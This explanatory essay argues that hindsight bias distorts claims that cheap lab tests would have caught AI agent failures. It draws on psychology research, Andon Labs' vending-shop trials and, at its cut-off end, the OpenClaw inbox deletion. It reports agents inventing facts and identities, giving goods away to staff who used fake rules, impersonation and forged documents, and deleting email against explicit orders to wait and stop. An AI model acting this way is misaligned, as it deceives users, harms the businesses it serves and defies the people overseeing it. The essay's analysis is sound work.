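# Hindsight bias in claims that laboratory tests would have caught AI agent failures

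## The objection and how knowing the outcome distorts it

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools, which let it carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code or filling in forms, with little human help. Developers and researchers test agents in the laboratory, but some faults come to light only when an agent is working with real people, accounts or systems. Critics often respond to such a field failure by claiming that a cheap laboratory test would have found the fault beforehand. This objection may be true of some failures and false of others, but it is hard to judge fairly because whoever judges it already knows what went wrong.

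*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's review process. A month earlier, the phone field might not have been on anyone's list of things to test. The error seems easy to foresee in hindsight because language models were making things up long before anyone let them fill in forms.

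### Controlled and open-world evaluation

People who raise the objection usually have a controlled evaluation in mind. The evaluator sets the tasks, environment and scoring in advance, and normally runs the test in a simulation or a sandbox, a sealed-off system where mistakes do no outside harm. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), for example, tests agents that operate ordinary computer software. It collects realistic workflows, turns each one into a reproducible computer environment, defines what the finished state should look like, and then audits the tasks in several layers. The auditing matters because small errors pile up over a long workflow, and a strong agent can exploit vague scoring to earn credit for work it has not done.

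An open-world evaluation is a long, loosely specified task that an agent carries out in a real setting, and people judge it mainly by reading what the agent did. Kapoor and colleagues, who introduced the term, classify a test by five features: whether it runs among live users and services, whether the task would take a person days or weeks, whether there are few enough tasks to allow close reading, whether people may step in when the agent hits an irrelevant obstacle, and whether people judge the result from the logs or from a single score. No single feature decides the classification, and they count a project in which agents wrote a C compiler as open-world even though it ran in a sandbox.

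Judged by its final state, the App Store run was a success, because the app is live in the store. But the logs showed that the agent had invented a phone number. A controlled version that checked only whether the submission went through would have passed this agent. To catch the fault, the designer would have had to decide beforehand to check the phone field, or someone would have had to read the logs without knowing what to look for.

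Evaluators can also read logs from sandboxed tests. Kapoor and colleagues treat benchmarks with log analysis as a separate level, just below open-world evaluation. But they warn that the transcripts of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and that a single pass may miss something notable. Open-world evaluation is limited too, because the agent makes only one or a few attempts. From these, a team can learn that an agent is able to do something, but very little about how often it does.

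### Three versions of the objection

"A cheap test would have found it" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

In the reproduction version, the claim is that a test built today could make the agent fail in the same way. Anyone can check this by building the test. In the record version, the claim is that an earlier test had already shown the failure. Checking this means finding the document and reading its date. In the foresight version, the most ambitious of the three, the claim is that an ordinary team with a modest budget and no knowledge of the outcome would have found the fault. This is the version that makes a developer look careless or a field trial look like a waste of money. Nobody can look up whether it is true, because it concerns something that never happened.

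Critics tend to offer evidence for reproduction and draw the conclusion about foresight. Suppose someone now builds a mock submission form with a compulsory phone field, gives the agent no number to put in it, and sees the agent invent one in six runs out of ten. (The figures in this example are made up.) For a team working before the event to find the same fault, somebody had to think of the situation, the team had to pick it from among the other candidates, the agent had to misbehave during the test, and somebody had to notice. The chance of finding the fault is then a product:

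P(found) = P(thought of) × P(picked, if thought of) × P(agent fails, if tested) × P(noticed, if it fails)

The mock form measures only the agent's failure rate, 0.6. If half of all ordinary teams would have thought of the phone field, a fifth of those would have spent part of their budget testing it, and four fifths of those whose test produced an invented number would have noticed it, the chance that an ordinary team would have caught the failure is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 5%. Even if repeating the test made the agent certain to fail at least once, the chance would rise only to 8%. The person who builds the mock form today avoids these difficulties because they have heard about the failure and already know to test the phone field and look for an invented number.

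Knowing the outcome also makes finding the fault look like less work than it would have been. Running one well-aimed test takes little work, but a team with forty equally plausible candidate tests would run about twenty, on average, before reaching the right one. The work of finding the fault includes all the tests that found nothing.

One reasonable reply is that a rich enough sandbox can contain many traps at once, so a team need not have thought of each fault separately, and a careful reader of the logs may notice things that nobody planned for. Where such broad testing was standard practice, the team was much more likely to have included the situation and noticed the result, which makes the foresight version of the claim much more plausible. Still, its defenders need to base their estimates on more than the sense that the fault was obvious, which fifty years of psychological research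 has shown to be a poor guide.

### The experiments on hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable after learning its outcome. The classic demonstration is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible endings. One group was given nothing else. Four other groups were also told that one of the endings had occurred, and for three of those groups this was false. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the passage.

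Students who were not told the ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while students who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. A false report of a Gurkha victory also raised the estimate for that ending, from 21.3% to 38.4%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with 24 reported endings, and each report raised the average estimate for its ending, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points.

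Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed relevant. The passage mentions that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, one group of students who weren't told the ending rated this detail 4.28, while those who had read that the British won rated it 5.78. Someone who rereads an agent's old test logs after a failure is in much the same position, because an odd line that no one would have stopped at before now looks like a warning.

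Some of this shift could be legitimate learning, as Fischhoff concedes. Someone who had seen four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won, would be right to raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances on hearing of another Gurkha victory. Likewise, one invented phone number is a reason to expect more. But learning an outcome cannot change what people would have thought without it, which is what Fischhoff's other two experiments asked about.

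In Experiment 2, 80 students read an ending and then had to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Their average estimates were still higher than those of students who had not known the ending for 13 of 16 reported endings, and the mean gap was 9.2 points. In Experiment 3, 94 students took part, and those who knew an ending had to guess the answers of students who did not. Their estimates were too high for 14 of 16 endings, by a mean of 8.7 points. These instructions reduced the ending's effect by a fifth at most, and neither reduction was statistically significant. Anyone who makes the foresight version of the objection has to make the same kind of guess as in Experiment 3, about what other people would have seen without knowing the outcome.

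Wu, Shimojo and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, found a similar distortion with photographs. Ninety-seven people watched blurred pictures partly sharpen and judged whether each contained a person. Other participants estimated how many of these viewers had reported seeing one. Among pictures with the same true rate of reports, participants who had first seen the sharp original gave estimates about 35 percentage points higher for pictures with a person than for pictures without. The gap was 18 points for participants who had only read whether there was a person, and 8 for those who had no such information. It would be a stretch to apply these numbers to software, but they suggest that a critic who has studied the transcript of a failure may be a worse judge of what others would have noticed than one who has only heard about it.

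Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, extended the study of hindsight bias from historical events to scientific results. They were concerned with observers who call a finding highly predictable and conclude that the study was unnecessary. The objection makes nearly the same claim about field trials of agents. Slovic and Fischhoff's participants read how an experiment worked, then one group saw its result while another considered that result only as a possibility. According to *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023), those who saw the result found it less surprising and thought it more likely to occur again. Having to explain how the opposite result could have occurred reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

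### How large the effect is

In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) closely replicated one experiment from each of the two classic papers. They found an effect of d = 0.60 in Fischhoff's Experiment 2, with 890 participants, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Their replication of Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment had 608 participants and gave d = 0.40, according to the entry for *On the psychology of experimental surprises* in the atlas of replications from FORRT, an open-science organisation.

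Other studies have found little evidence of the bias. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered replication of Fischhoff's Experiment 2 with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgements with and without the outcome. An exploratory analysis pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of d = 0.12. FORRT's entry for Fischhoff's paper lists one more failed replication, by Pinto (2024). The Seda and Pinto projects both also looked at depressive symptoms, and they are similar enough that they may not be independent. Munnich and colleagues tested for the bias in judgements of scientific results in two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students, and saw little sign of it. They suspect their procedure was responsible. Every participant had to explain an alternative outcome before rating how surprising the real one was,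 which is close to the exercise that had weakened the effect in 1977.

Meta-analyses are a better guide to the overall size of hindsight bias than single studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 effects from 95 studies and found an average effect size (d) of 0.39. If people's likelihood ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher likelihood than about 65% of the people who do not know it. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an older meta-analysis of 122 studies, reported a correlation of 0.17 and called the effect small. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 between groups of equal size corresponds to a d of roughly 0.35. The older paper also estimated that the bias would change the decisions of between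 0% and 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what kind of outcome information they had.

An effect of this size is too small to make an unforeseeable failure look obvious by itself. In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling participants the ending roughly doubled the odds they gave it on average, and at most multiplied them by 3.5, with the largest effects for the least likely endings. If a team that didn't know the outcome would have given an agent failure a 5% chance, doubling the odds raises that to about 10%, and multiplying them by 3.5 raises it to about 16%. A critic who is sure that anyone would have seen the failure coming must think its chance was much higher, so either the critic has real evidence or something these experiments didn't measure is adding to the bias.

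Hindsight bias may well be stronger in readers of incident reports than in Fischhoff's students. The students saw all four possible endings, whereas the reader of an incident report sees only the one that happened. Roese and Vohs (2012) also conclude, in their review *Hindsight Bias*, that the bias grows when the outcome has a simple causal explanation and that better stories produce more of it, which matters here because published accounts of agent failures are often very good stories.

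### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels. The lowest is memory distortion, in which people misremember their own earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"). The other two are inevitability, the belief that things could not have gone otherwise ("It had to happen"), and foreseeability, the belief that one could have known ("I knew it would happen").

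Memory distortion can affect critics who claim to have predicted a failure. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events on the trips were, and later asked them to recall their answers. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred. A dated document from before the failure can show whether a critic predicted it. A sense of inevitability mostly affects claims that a test would have reproduced the failure. Repeating the situation a few dozen times can check these claims, since an agent that was bound to fail should fail again. The foresight version of the objection relies on the critic's sense that the failure was foreseeable, and extends it from what the critic could have known to what an ordinary team could have known.

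People's memories of what they expected don't always shift together with their judgments of how foreseeable or inevitable the outcome was. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their own expectations shifted towards the outcome by 7.2 points, while their ratings of foreseeability fell by 12.6 points and their ratings of inevitability fell by 8.5. So a critic who misremembers having predicted a failure could still be right that a competent team would have found it.

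Hindsight bias is easy to confuse with two related errors. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, regardless of what the decision-maker knew. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey, even participants who agreed that they should ignore the outcome let it affect their ratings. The curse of knowledge is the tendency to assume that other people know what one knows, whether or not an outcome is involved. For example, a specialist in testing agents might assume that every product team would have thought of the same trap.

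### Going by the record

Hindsight bias does not justify dismissing the objection. Some failures really were foreseen, and those look obvious afterwards too. We can therefore tell very little from a failure's seeming obvious about whether it was foreseen, and "that's just hindsight" is no better an answer than "anyone could have seen it coming".

Roese and Vohs open their review with a malpractice case that suggests a way to avoid hindsight bias. A physician misses a tumour on an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. In court, a second physician, who has seen a later X-ray with an unmistakable growth on it, argues that the first should have spotted the tumour. The earlier X-ray still exists, and it is much better evidence than the later one of what a doctor could have seen at the time.

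For an agent failure, the equivalent of the earlier film is the prior record, meaning everything people had published or logged beforehand that showed or predicted the failure. This record comes in four grades, illustrated here with the phone number.

| Grade of prior record | What the record holds | What it would be for the invented phone number |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | An earlier test in which the failure occurred | A test log in which an agent enters an invented number in a form |
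| Predicted | A written forecast of this failure | A memo warning that agents will invent contact details for app review |
| Kind known | A forecast of the general type only | A warning that language models make things up |
| Unrecorded | Nothing found | No earlier test or warning that fits |

A grade of "shown" settles the record version of the objection. It is also the best support the foresight version can have, provided that the earlier testers were an ordinary team with ordinary means. "Predicted" is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who lists a hundred possible failures will be right about a few. A fair assessment also counts the predicted failures that did not occur when the agent was put in the situation. "Kind known" gives a team hardly any guidance about which test to build. "Unrecorded" means only that a search found nothing. Developers keep many of their test results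 private, so one of them may have already recorded the failure.

The grade also depends on how specifically the failure is worded. The App Store failure could be described as "the agent made something up", which people had put on record many times, or as "the agent gave a false phone number to Apple's reviewers", which perhaps nobody had. A critic can win almost any argument by using the broad wording, and a developer can do the same with the narrow one. A sensible middle course is to word the failure before searching the record, just specifically enough that an engineer could build a test from the description.

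Moving from a grade to a verdict on the objection requires answering four questions. One is what was on record, and when. A document counts only if it predates the failure, and it supports the foresight version much more if it was somewhere an ordinary team would have looked.

Another question is what a test would have needed to contain. In the phone number case, it would have needed a form that requires a number, an agent that doesn't have one, and a scorer who checks that field. The critic has a strong case if a team would have included all three for other reasons. But if the idea of checking the field comes from the failure itself, the critic has shown only that the failure can be reproduced.

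The cost of a field run also has to be compared with the resources a test would have required, including computing, the hours spent building it and reading its results, and the effort spent on other tests that would have found nothing. The App Store run cost about $1,000, of which 97.5% went on checking whether Apple had finished its review, while developing the app used $25 worth of tokens. A laboratory copy of the review process might have saved most of the $1,000, but it would have taken work to build.

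A small team that wanted its app in the store had less reason to suspect the phone field, and so to test it, than Apple or the model's developer. Apple has an interest in truthful contact details from the people who submit apps, and the developer could have tested for invented ones across many kinds of forms.

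## Shops run by AI agents, where a simulation came first

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives AI agents businesses to run and records what happens, built a simulated shop before it opened a real one. Its trials are a good test of the objection because the simulation is dated, so we can see which of the real shops' failures had already appeared in it.

### The simulated vending machine

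*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) describes the simulation. An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots, and pays $2 a day to operate it. It uses a search engine to look for wholesalers, orders stock by email, and sends instructions to a second agent, which stands in for a human worker and can fill the machine, collect the cash and set prices. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies. The customers never say anything, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the price, the weekday, the month, the weather and the range of products, with some random noise.

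A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent fails to pay its fee ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth: its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Backlund and Petersson ran nine models five times each and had one person play for five hours through a chat interface. The table gives some of the results.

| Player | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold |
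|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human player on average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. In the shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent knew which day to expect a delivery and tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. Instead of waiting or checking again later, as a person would have, it declared the business closed, mistook the $2 fee still being charged to its account for theft, and emailed the FBI. The worst o3-mini run began with the same mistake. That agent later started typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and got nothing done in its last 1,300 or so messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku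 wrongly concluded that a supplier had kept its money, and gave the supplier one second to pay $30,926.50.

Two less dramatic observations are more relevant to what came later. In the most profitable Sonnet run, the agent ordered new goods when the machine ran low instead of restocking it from storage. Sonnet also wrote itself long daily summaries and never reread them.

### The office shop

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then worked with Andon Labs to open a real shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with suppliers. Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge and, without the agent's knowledge, also played the wholesalers. Unlike the simulated customers, Anthropic's staff could talk to the agent. They messaged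 it on Slack, a workplace chat service, to ask for products, report problems and, from the start, see what they could get away with.

The shop was running by the end of March 2025, so only work published by about then counts as prior record. Anthropic published its account of the first phase of the trial, Project Vend, in June. The shop had lost money. Some of the agent's mistakes were small, such as passing up $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that sells online for $15, but four others are worth grading.

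The most expensive failure began when an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke. Others wanted one too, and the agent quoted prices for what it called "specialty metal items" without checking what they would cost. It bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. In the simulation, GPT-4o mini had also priced too low. On average, it sold 129 more units than the human player but finished with $262 less. But Backlund and Petersson do not report that it sold below cost, and no customer in the simulation was waiting for a quote. An engineer might describe the office failure as "the agent quotes a price on request without checking its own costs". At that level of description, the record contained only the general type of failure, underpricing, so the grade is "kind known".

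The agent also let staff talk it into handing out discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned why it offered a 25% staff discount when nearly every customer was staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

There was already plenty of evidence of similar failures. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that five AI assistants regularly told users what they wanted to hear, for example by dropping a correct answer when the user doubted it. In December 2023, a chatbot on a Californian car dealer's website agreed to sell a visitor a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia et al., 2024) had models bargain with one another and found that a model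 could improve its payoff against GPT-4 by 20% by pretending to be desperate. If the failure is described as "an agent gives up money to someone who pleads or pushes", then earlier tests had shown it, though in models other than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The third failure was that the agent, for a time, told customers to send payments to a made-up account on Venmo, a payment app. Companies already knew that a model could give customers false information about money. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. That case showed the general type of failure but would not have led anyone to check payment details in particular, so this failure is also "kind known". The simulation came close to testing for this kind of error, because the agent had to include an account number in every order it emailed to a wholesaler.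 But simulated customers paid the machine, so the agent never had to tell anyone where to send money.

The fourth failure was much stranger. On 31 March the agent described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who does not exist. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. It also said it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after noticing that the date was 1 April, and it made up a meeting at which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke.

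The grade for this episode depends almost entirely on how the failure is worded. If the wording is "a model claims to be human", the failure was already on record. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4, during a safety test, had told a hired worker that it was a person with poor eyesight so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. But GPT-4 was pretending in order to get something done, and Claudius had nothing to gain from the blazer, so a test built on the GPT-4 case would probably have missed it. This kind of false identity therefore appears to be unrecorded. The alarmed emails to security have a much closer match in the simulated agent that wrote to the FBI, so the simulation had already shown the spiral of alarm.

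Anthropic's staff do not know what set the episode off. They note that parts of the set-up were deceptive, since the agent believed it was using email when it was using Slack, but they do not claim that this was the cause. A critic who says that a cheap test would have found this failure would have trouble designing the test even now. We also cannot estimate from one episode in a trial of about a month how many test runs it would have taken to see another.

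### Customers who talk back

Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs and co-wrote the Vending-Bench paper, put the gap between simulation and shop down mainly to people. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Petersson said that human customers could interact with the agent, which "created all of these strange scenarios". (The same article has AI bots playing the simulation's customers, but the paper describes only the formula.)

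This explanation fits the tungsten cubes and the discounts, which both started with a customer's message. It fits the other two failures less well. Anthropic does not report that anyone tricked the agent into inventing a Venmo account, and the agent invented Sarah before anyone had questioned its identity.

Evaluators also cannot tell whether an agent in a simulation is treating customers as it would treat real ones or acting on the belief that nobody can get hurt, according to a summary of a 2026 talk on Andon Labs' work from the conference AI Engineer (2026). If it is acting on that belief, even a simulation with the right customers might not show how the agent would treat real ones.

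It is easier to judge whether haggling customers were an obvious addition beforehand than to settle most questions of this kind, because the components needed to simulate them already existed. GPT-4o was writing the wholesalers' emails in Vending-Bench and could have written customers' messages too. The human player had tried to negotiate prices with the wholesalers. In 2024, Yao, Shinn and colleagues had released *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which one language model plays a customer and another serves that customer while following a shop's written rules.

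Backlund and Petersson had a good reason to leave such customers out of the benchmark. They were testing whether an agent could stay coherent over a long period when each separate task was easy, and persuasive customers would have made a poor result harder to interpret. The silent customers became a gap only when Anthropic and Andon Labs planned a shop where customers could chat with the agent. A team planning that shop would very likely have thought of a customer who asks for a discount, and the agent agreed to such requests so often that a few afternoons of simulated haggling would probably have exposed the fault. The foresight version of the objection is therefore sound for the discounts.

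The claim that a test would have caught the failure is weaker for the cubes. A request for any item the shop did not stock might have exposed the agent's careless price quotes, but someone would first have had to think of a snack shop taking special orders. Anthropic had told the agent that it could stock unusual items, which gave the planners a weak hint.

Later simulations borrowed from the real shops. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a successor that simulates a full year, includes adversarial suppliers and delayed deliveries, and builds on lessons from real deployments. *AutoVend* (2026) lists five other simulated retail businesses that existed by October 2026, ranging from a single online store to a supermarket. These benchmarks mainly score how much money the agent ends up with, and it is hard to tell from that score alone why an agent did badly. In the office shop, such a score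 would have reflected the cost of the discounts without showing that customers had talked the agent into them.

### What people knew before the newsroom trial

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) calls all the company's agents "very sycophantic" and lists giving discounts against explicit instructions as a common mistake. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay for it out of the new credit. Another customer asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck was on the menu, and the agent offered one for $1, as the car dealer's chatbot had done with the Tahoe.

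The report also describes how some customers copied an employee's Slack profile and convinced an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The trick worked because Andon Labs' software showed its agents only the names of Slack users. A person still had to approve purchases, so no order went through. Andon Labs wrote that the incident "could have easily been prevented with better foresight", and added that it is hard to identify every security flaw before deployment. Its claim about foresight deserves the same caution as a critic's, because Andon Labs already knew how the trick had worked, and developers are as open to hindsight bias as anyone else. Still, it does not take much imagination to foresee that somebody might copy a colleague's name and picture.

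Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, describes the second phase. Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. Anthropic had moved the agent to newer models, given it a web browser and a customer database, and made sure that it could always see what it had paid for its stock. One of the most helpful changes was a rule that the agent had to look up prices and delivery times before answering a product request. This directly addressed the fault behind the tungsten cubes.

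The discounts were harder to fix. Anthropic appointed a second agent as chief executive and instructed it to restrain the first. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, though some of the fall may be because Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of asking for deals. But the chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, so the shop kept losing money in other ways. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots.

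Those same staff found new ways to fool the agents. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until someone mentioned a 1958 American law against trading onion futures. Another employee claimed that a whole department had voted in a naming contest, and the shopkeeping agent ended up announcing that a member of staff was the new chief executive. Test designers could easily have scripted a customer asking for a discount. They are unlikely to have scripted the onion contract, though they could conceivably have tested more broadly whether the agent checks the law before signing contracts.

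In mid-November 2025, when the pranks at Anthropic slowed down, the company handed the agent to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The Journal's reporter, in an article that To Vima republished, wrote that the agent worked for three weeks and that the business is now bankrupt. Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, puts the loss at more than $1,000. The Journal, as quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*, reported that the agent gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that someone had talked it into buying for "marketing purposes". All the prices dropped to zero after the newsroom's director of data journalism told the agent that it was breaking a company rule, which was plainly fake, and had to stop charging. The reporters also used forged board documents to get past the chief executive.

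FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) retold the story of the fake rule and commented, "I assume Anthropic knew this would happen". This is close to right in general terms, since someone at Anthropic probably expected trouble. It was already on record that an agent had given goods away under pressure in the first phase, and that an agent had obeyed a false authority in the MacBook case in August. Anthropic had also brought in the reporters specifically to attack the agent, and had added no new guardrails against such manipulation.

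The remark is still an assumption made after the result was known. Neither company seems to have published a forecast of how the agent would do in the newsroom, and there were reasons to expect it to resist customers better than before. Discounts had fallen by four fifths, the model was newer, and there was now a chief executive to protect the money from customers. A fair-minded observer in early November could have expected some losses without expecting the agent to lose almost everything.

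Even if Anthropic did know, the remark supports the objection less than it seems to. Anthropic had learned about this agent's gullibility mostly from real shops, where people had spent months trying to fool it. The newsroom result was predictable largely because of those earlier field trials. By November 2025 a laboratory could easily have copied the known tricks, and a critic could fairly ask what the newsroom added. But this does not show that a laboratory would have found the tricks without the shops.

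### Foreseeing a fault and fixing it

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. According to Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, the company said that running vending machines had become "too easy" for the best models. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge. It put another agent, Mona, in charge of a café in Stockholm. Several of the old faults came back.

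The café's agent, which at first ran on Google's Gemini, kept buying things the café did not need. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, in which the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that called for fresh ones. The baristas put the agent's odder purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame". Futurism's *Google Gemini runs entire coffee shop* also reports purchases of 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves.

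A screen in the café tracks the agent's money. When Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) came out in June, the screen showed 18,486 kronor left of the 300,000 (about $28,000) that the agent had started with on 15 March. Bad management does not account for all of this 94% fall, because it includes a month of setting up before the café opened in mid-April, the opening date given in AP's *The barista is human* (2026).

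The San Francisco agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent had written an attendance policy months before but had lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and reconsider whether the employee was a good fit. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) logs the case in August as an incident in which the agent's decisions caused serious financial harm. The store had not made a profit, but The Next Web gives no reason to think that the dismissal was the cause.

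None of this should have surprised anyone who had read the Vending-Bench paper. In February 2025, more than a year before the café's agent over-ordered napkins, the paper described an agent that reordered goods it already had. The forgotten policy resembles the daily summaries that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and never read, and the discount codes that came back within days of being abolished. For over-ordering, the record version of the objection is true, because a cheap simulation had already shown the fault, though it still occurred in the café.

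A team can fail to foresee a fault, because it had no warning or overlooked one, or it can fail to fix a fault it was warned about. The objection concerns only the first kind of failure, and critics who treat a fault's return as proof that nobody tested for it are confusing the two. Andon Labs would have learned very little about over-ordering from more testing beforehand.

A team can also know about a fault without knowing its cause. Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, blamed the café's repeat orders on the limited amount of text the model can take in at once, so that old orders drop out of view and the agent places them again. Yet Backlund and Petersson had found in 2025 that agents with a larger memory did worse than agents with a smaller one, and that there was almost no relation (a correlation of 0.167) between the day an agent's memory filled up and the day it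 stopped selling. Those results concern whole businesses ceasing to operate, and Hanna Petersson may well be right about the napkins. But a team trying to prevent over-ordering would not have known from the paper whether to enlarge the memory. Andon Labs later moved the café's agent to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. The new version checked its stock down to the box, but it also took a booking for a 150-person event and failed to tell the staff.

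Some faults survived because the trial was not meant to remove them. Andon Labs runs these businesses to watch agents go wrong, and says it never expected the San Francisco store to make a profit. An ordinary company that let a known fault run for months would have less excuse. The attendance policy looks fixable, since the agent found it once somebody told it to look. Anthropic had already learned in the second phase of Project Vend that compulsory checks worked better than a second agent acting as the boss. Instructing the agent to reread its staff rules every week might have been enough.

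## Two agents that passed a rehearsal and then failed

Andon Labs' simulated shop was a loose rehearsal for the real ones because its customers were silent. In a closer rehearsal, the agent does the same job on a smaller scale, or does the real job but stops before the end. Two agents that passed rehearsals like these failed in early 2026. For each, we can ask what the rehearsal left out and whether anyone would have thought to include it.

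### The deleted inbox

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted on X that an AI agent had been deleting her inbox while she tried to stop it. Her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that she ran on a Mac mini at home and controlled by chat from her phone. Fortune (2026) reported that the post made her the most talked-about person at Meta for a day.

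OpenClaw was already archiving old email from some of Yue's other accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. She asked it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting anyway. Willison (2026) describes her screenshot of the chat, in which the agent issues a command to trash everything older than 15 February that isn't on its keep list. Yue asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing, and told it to stop three times in the next three minutes. It kept going until she reached the computer and shut down the processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

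Yue had first used the same workflow on a small test inbox, her "toy inbox", where it worked for weeks. She later called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said the weeks of success had made her overconfident. She explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction to wait.

### How compaction can lose an instruction

A language model has no memory between steps of a task, so at every step the agent's software sends it the session so far: the user's messages, the model's replies, and the tools' output. All of this has to fit into the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. When an agent sorts email, most of that text is email, and it accumulates quickly.

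As the session approaches the limit, the software compacts it. Most agent software does this when the window is 90 to 95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). The software asks a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarise the work so far, then replaces the old text with the summary. OpenClaw summarises the older part of the conversation and leaves the most recent messages unchanged, according to its *Context Window & Compaction* (2026). The model then continues without anything the summary omits. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) sets out this new way for agents to fail.

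Yue's instruction was vulnerable to this because she gave it in the chat before the agent had read the inbox, which made it part of the older text that the software summarises. The summaries are also very short. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which sessions of 100,000 tokens shrank by a factor of 182 on average. A model writing such a summary mostly keeps what it needs to continue the task, such as the goal, the progress made and the next step. Waiting for Yue's approval was a condition on how to pursue the goal of cleaning up the inbox, and a summary can look complete without it.

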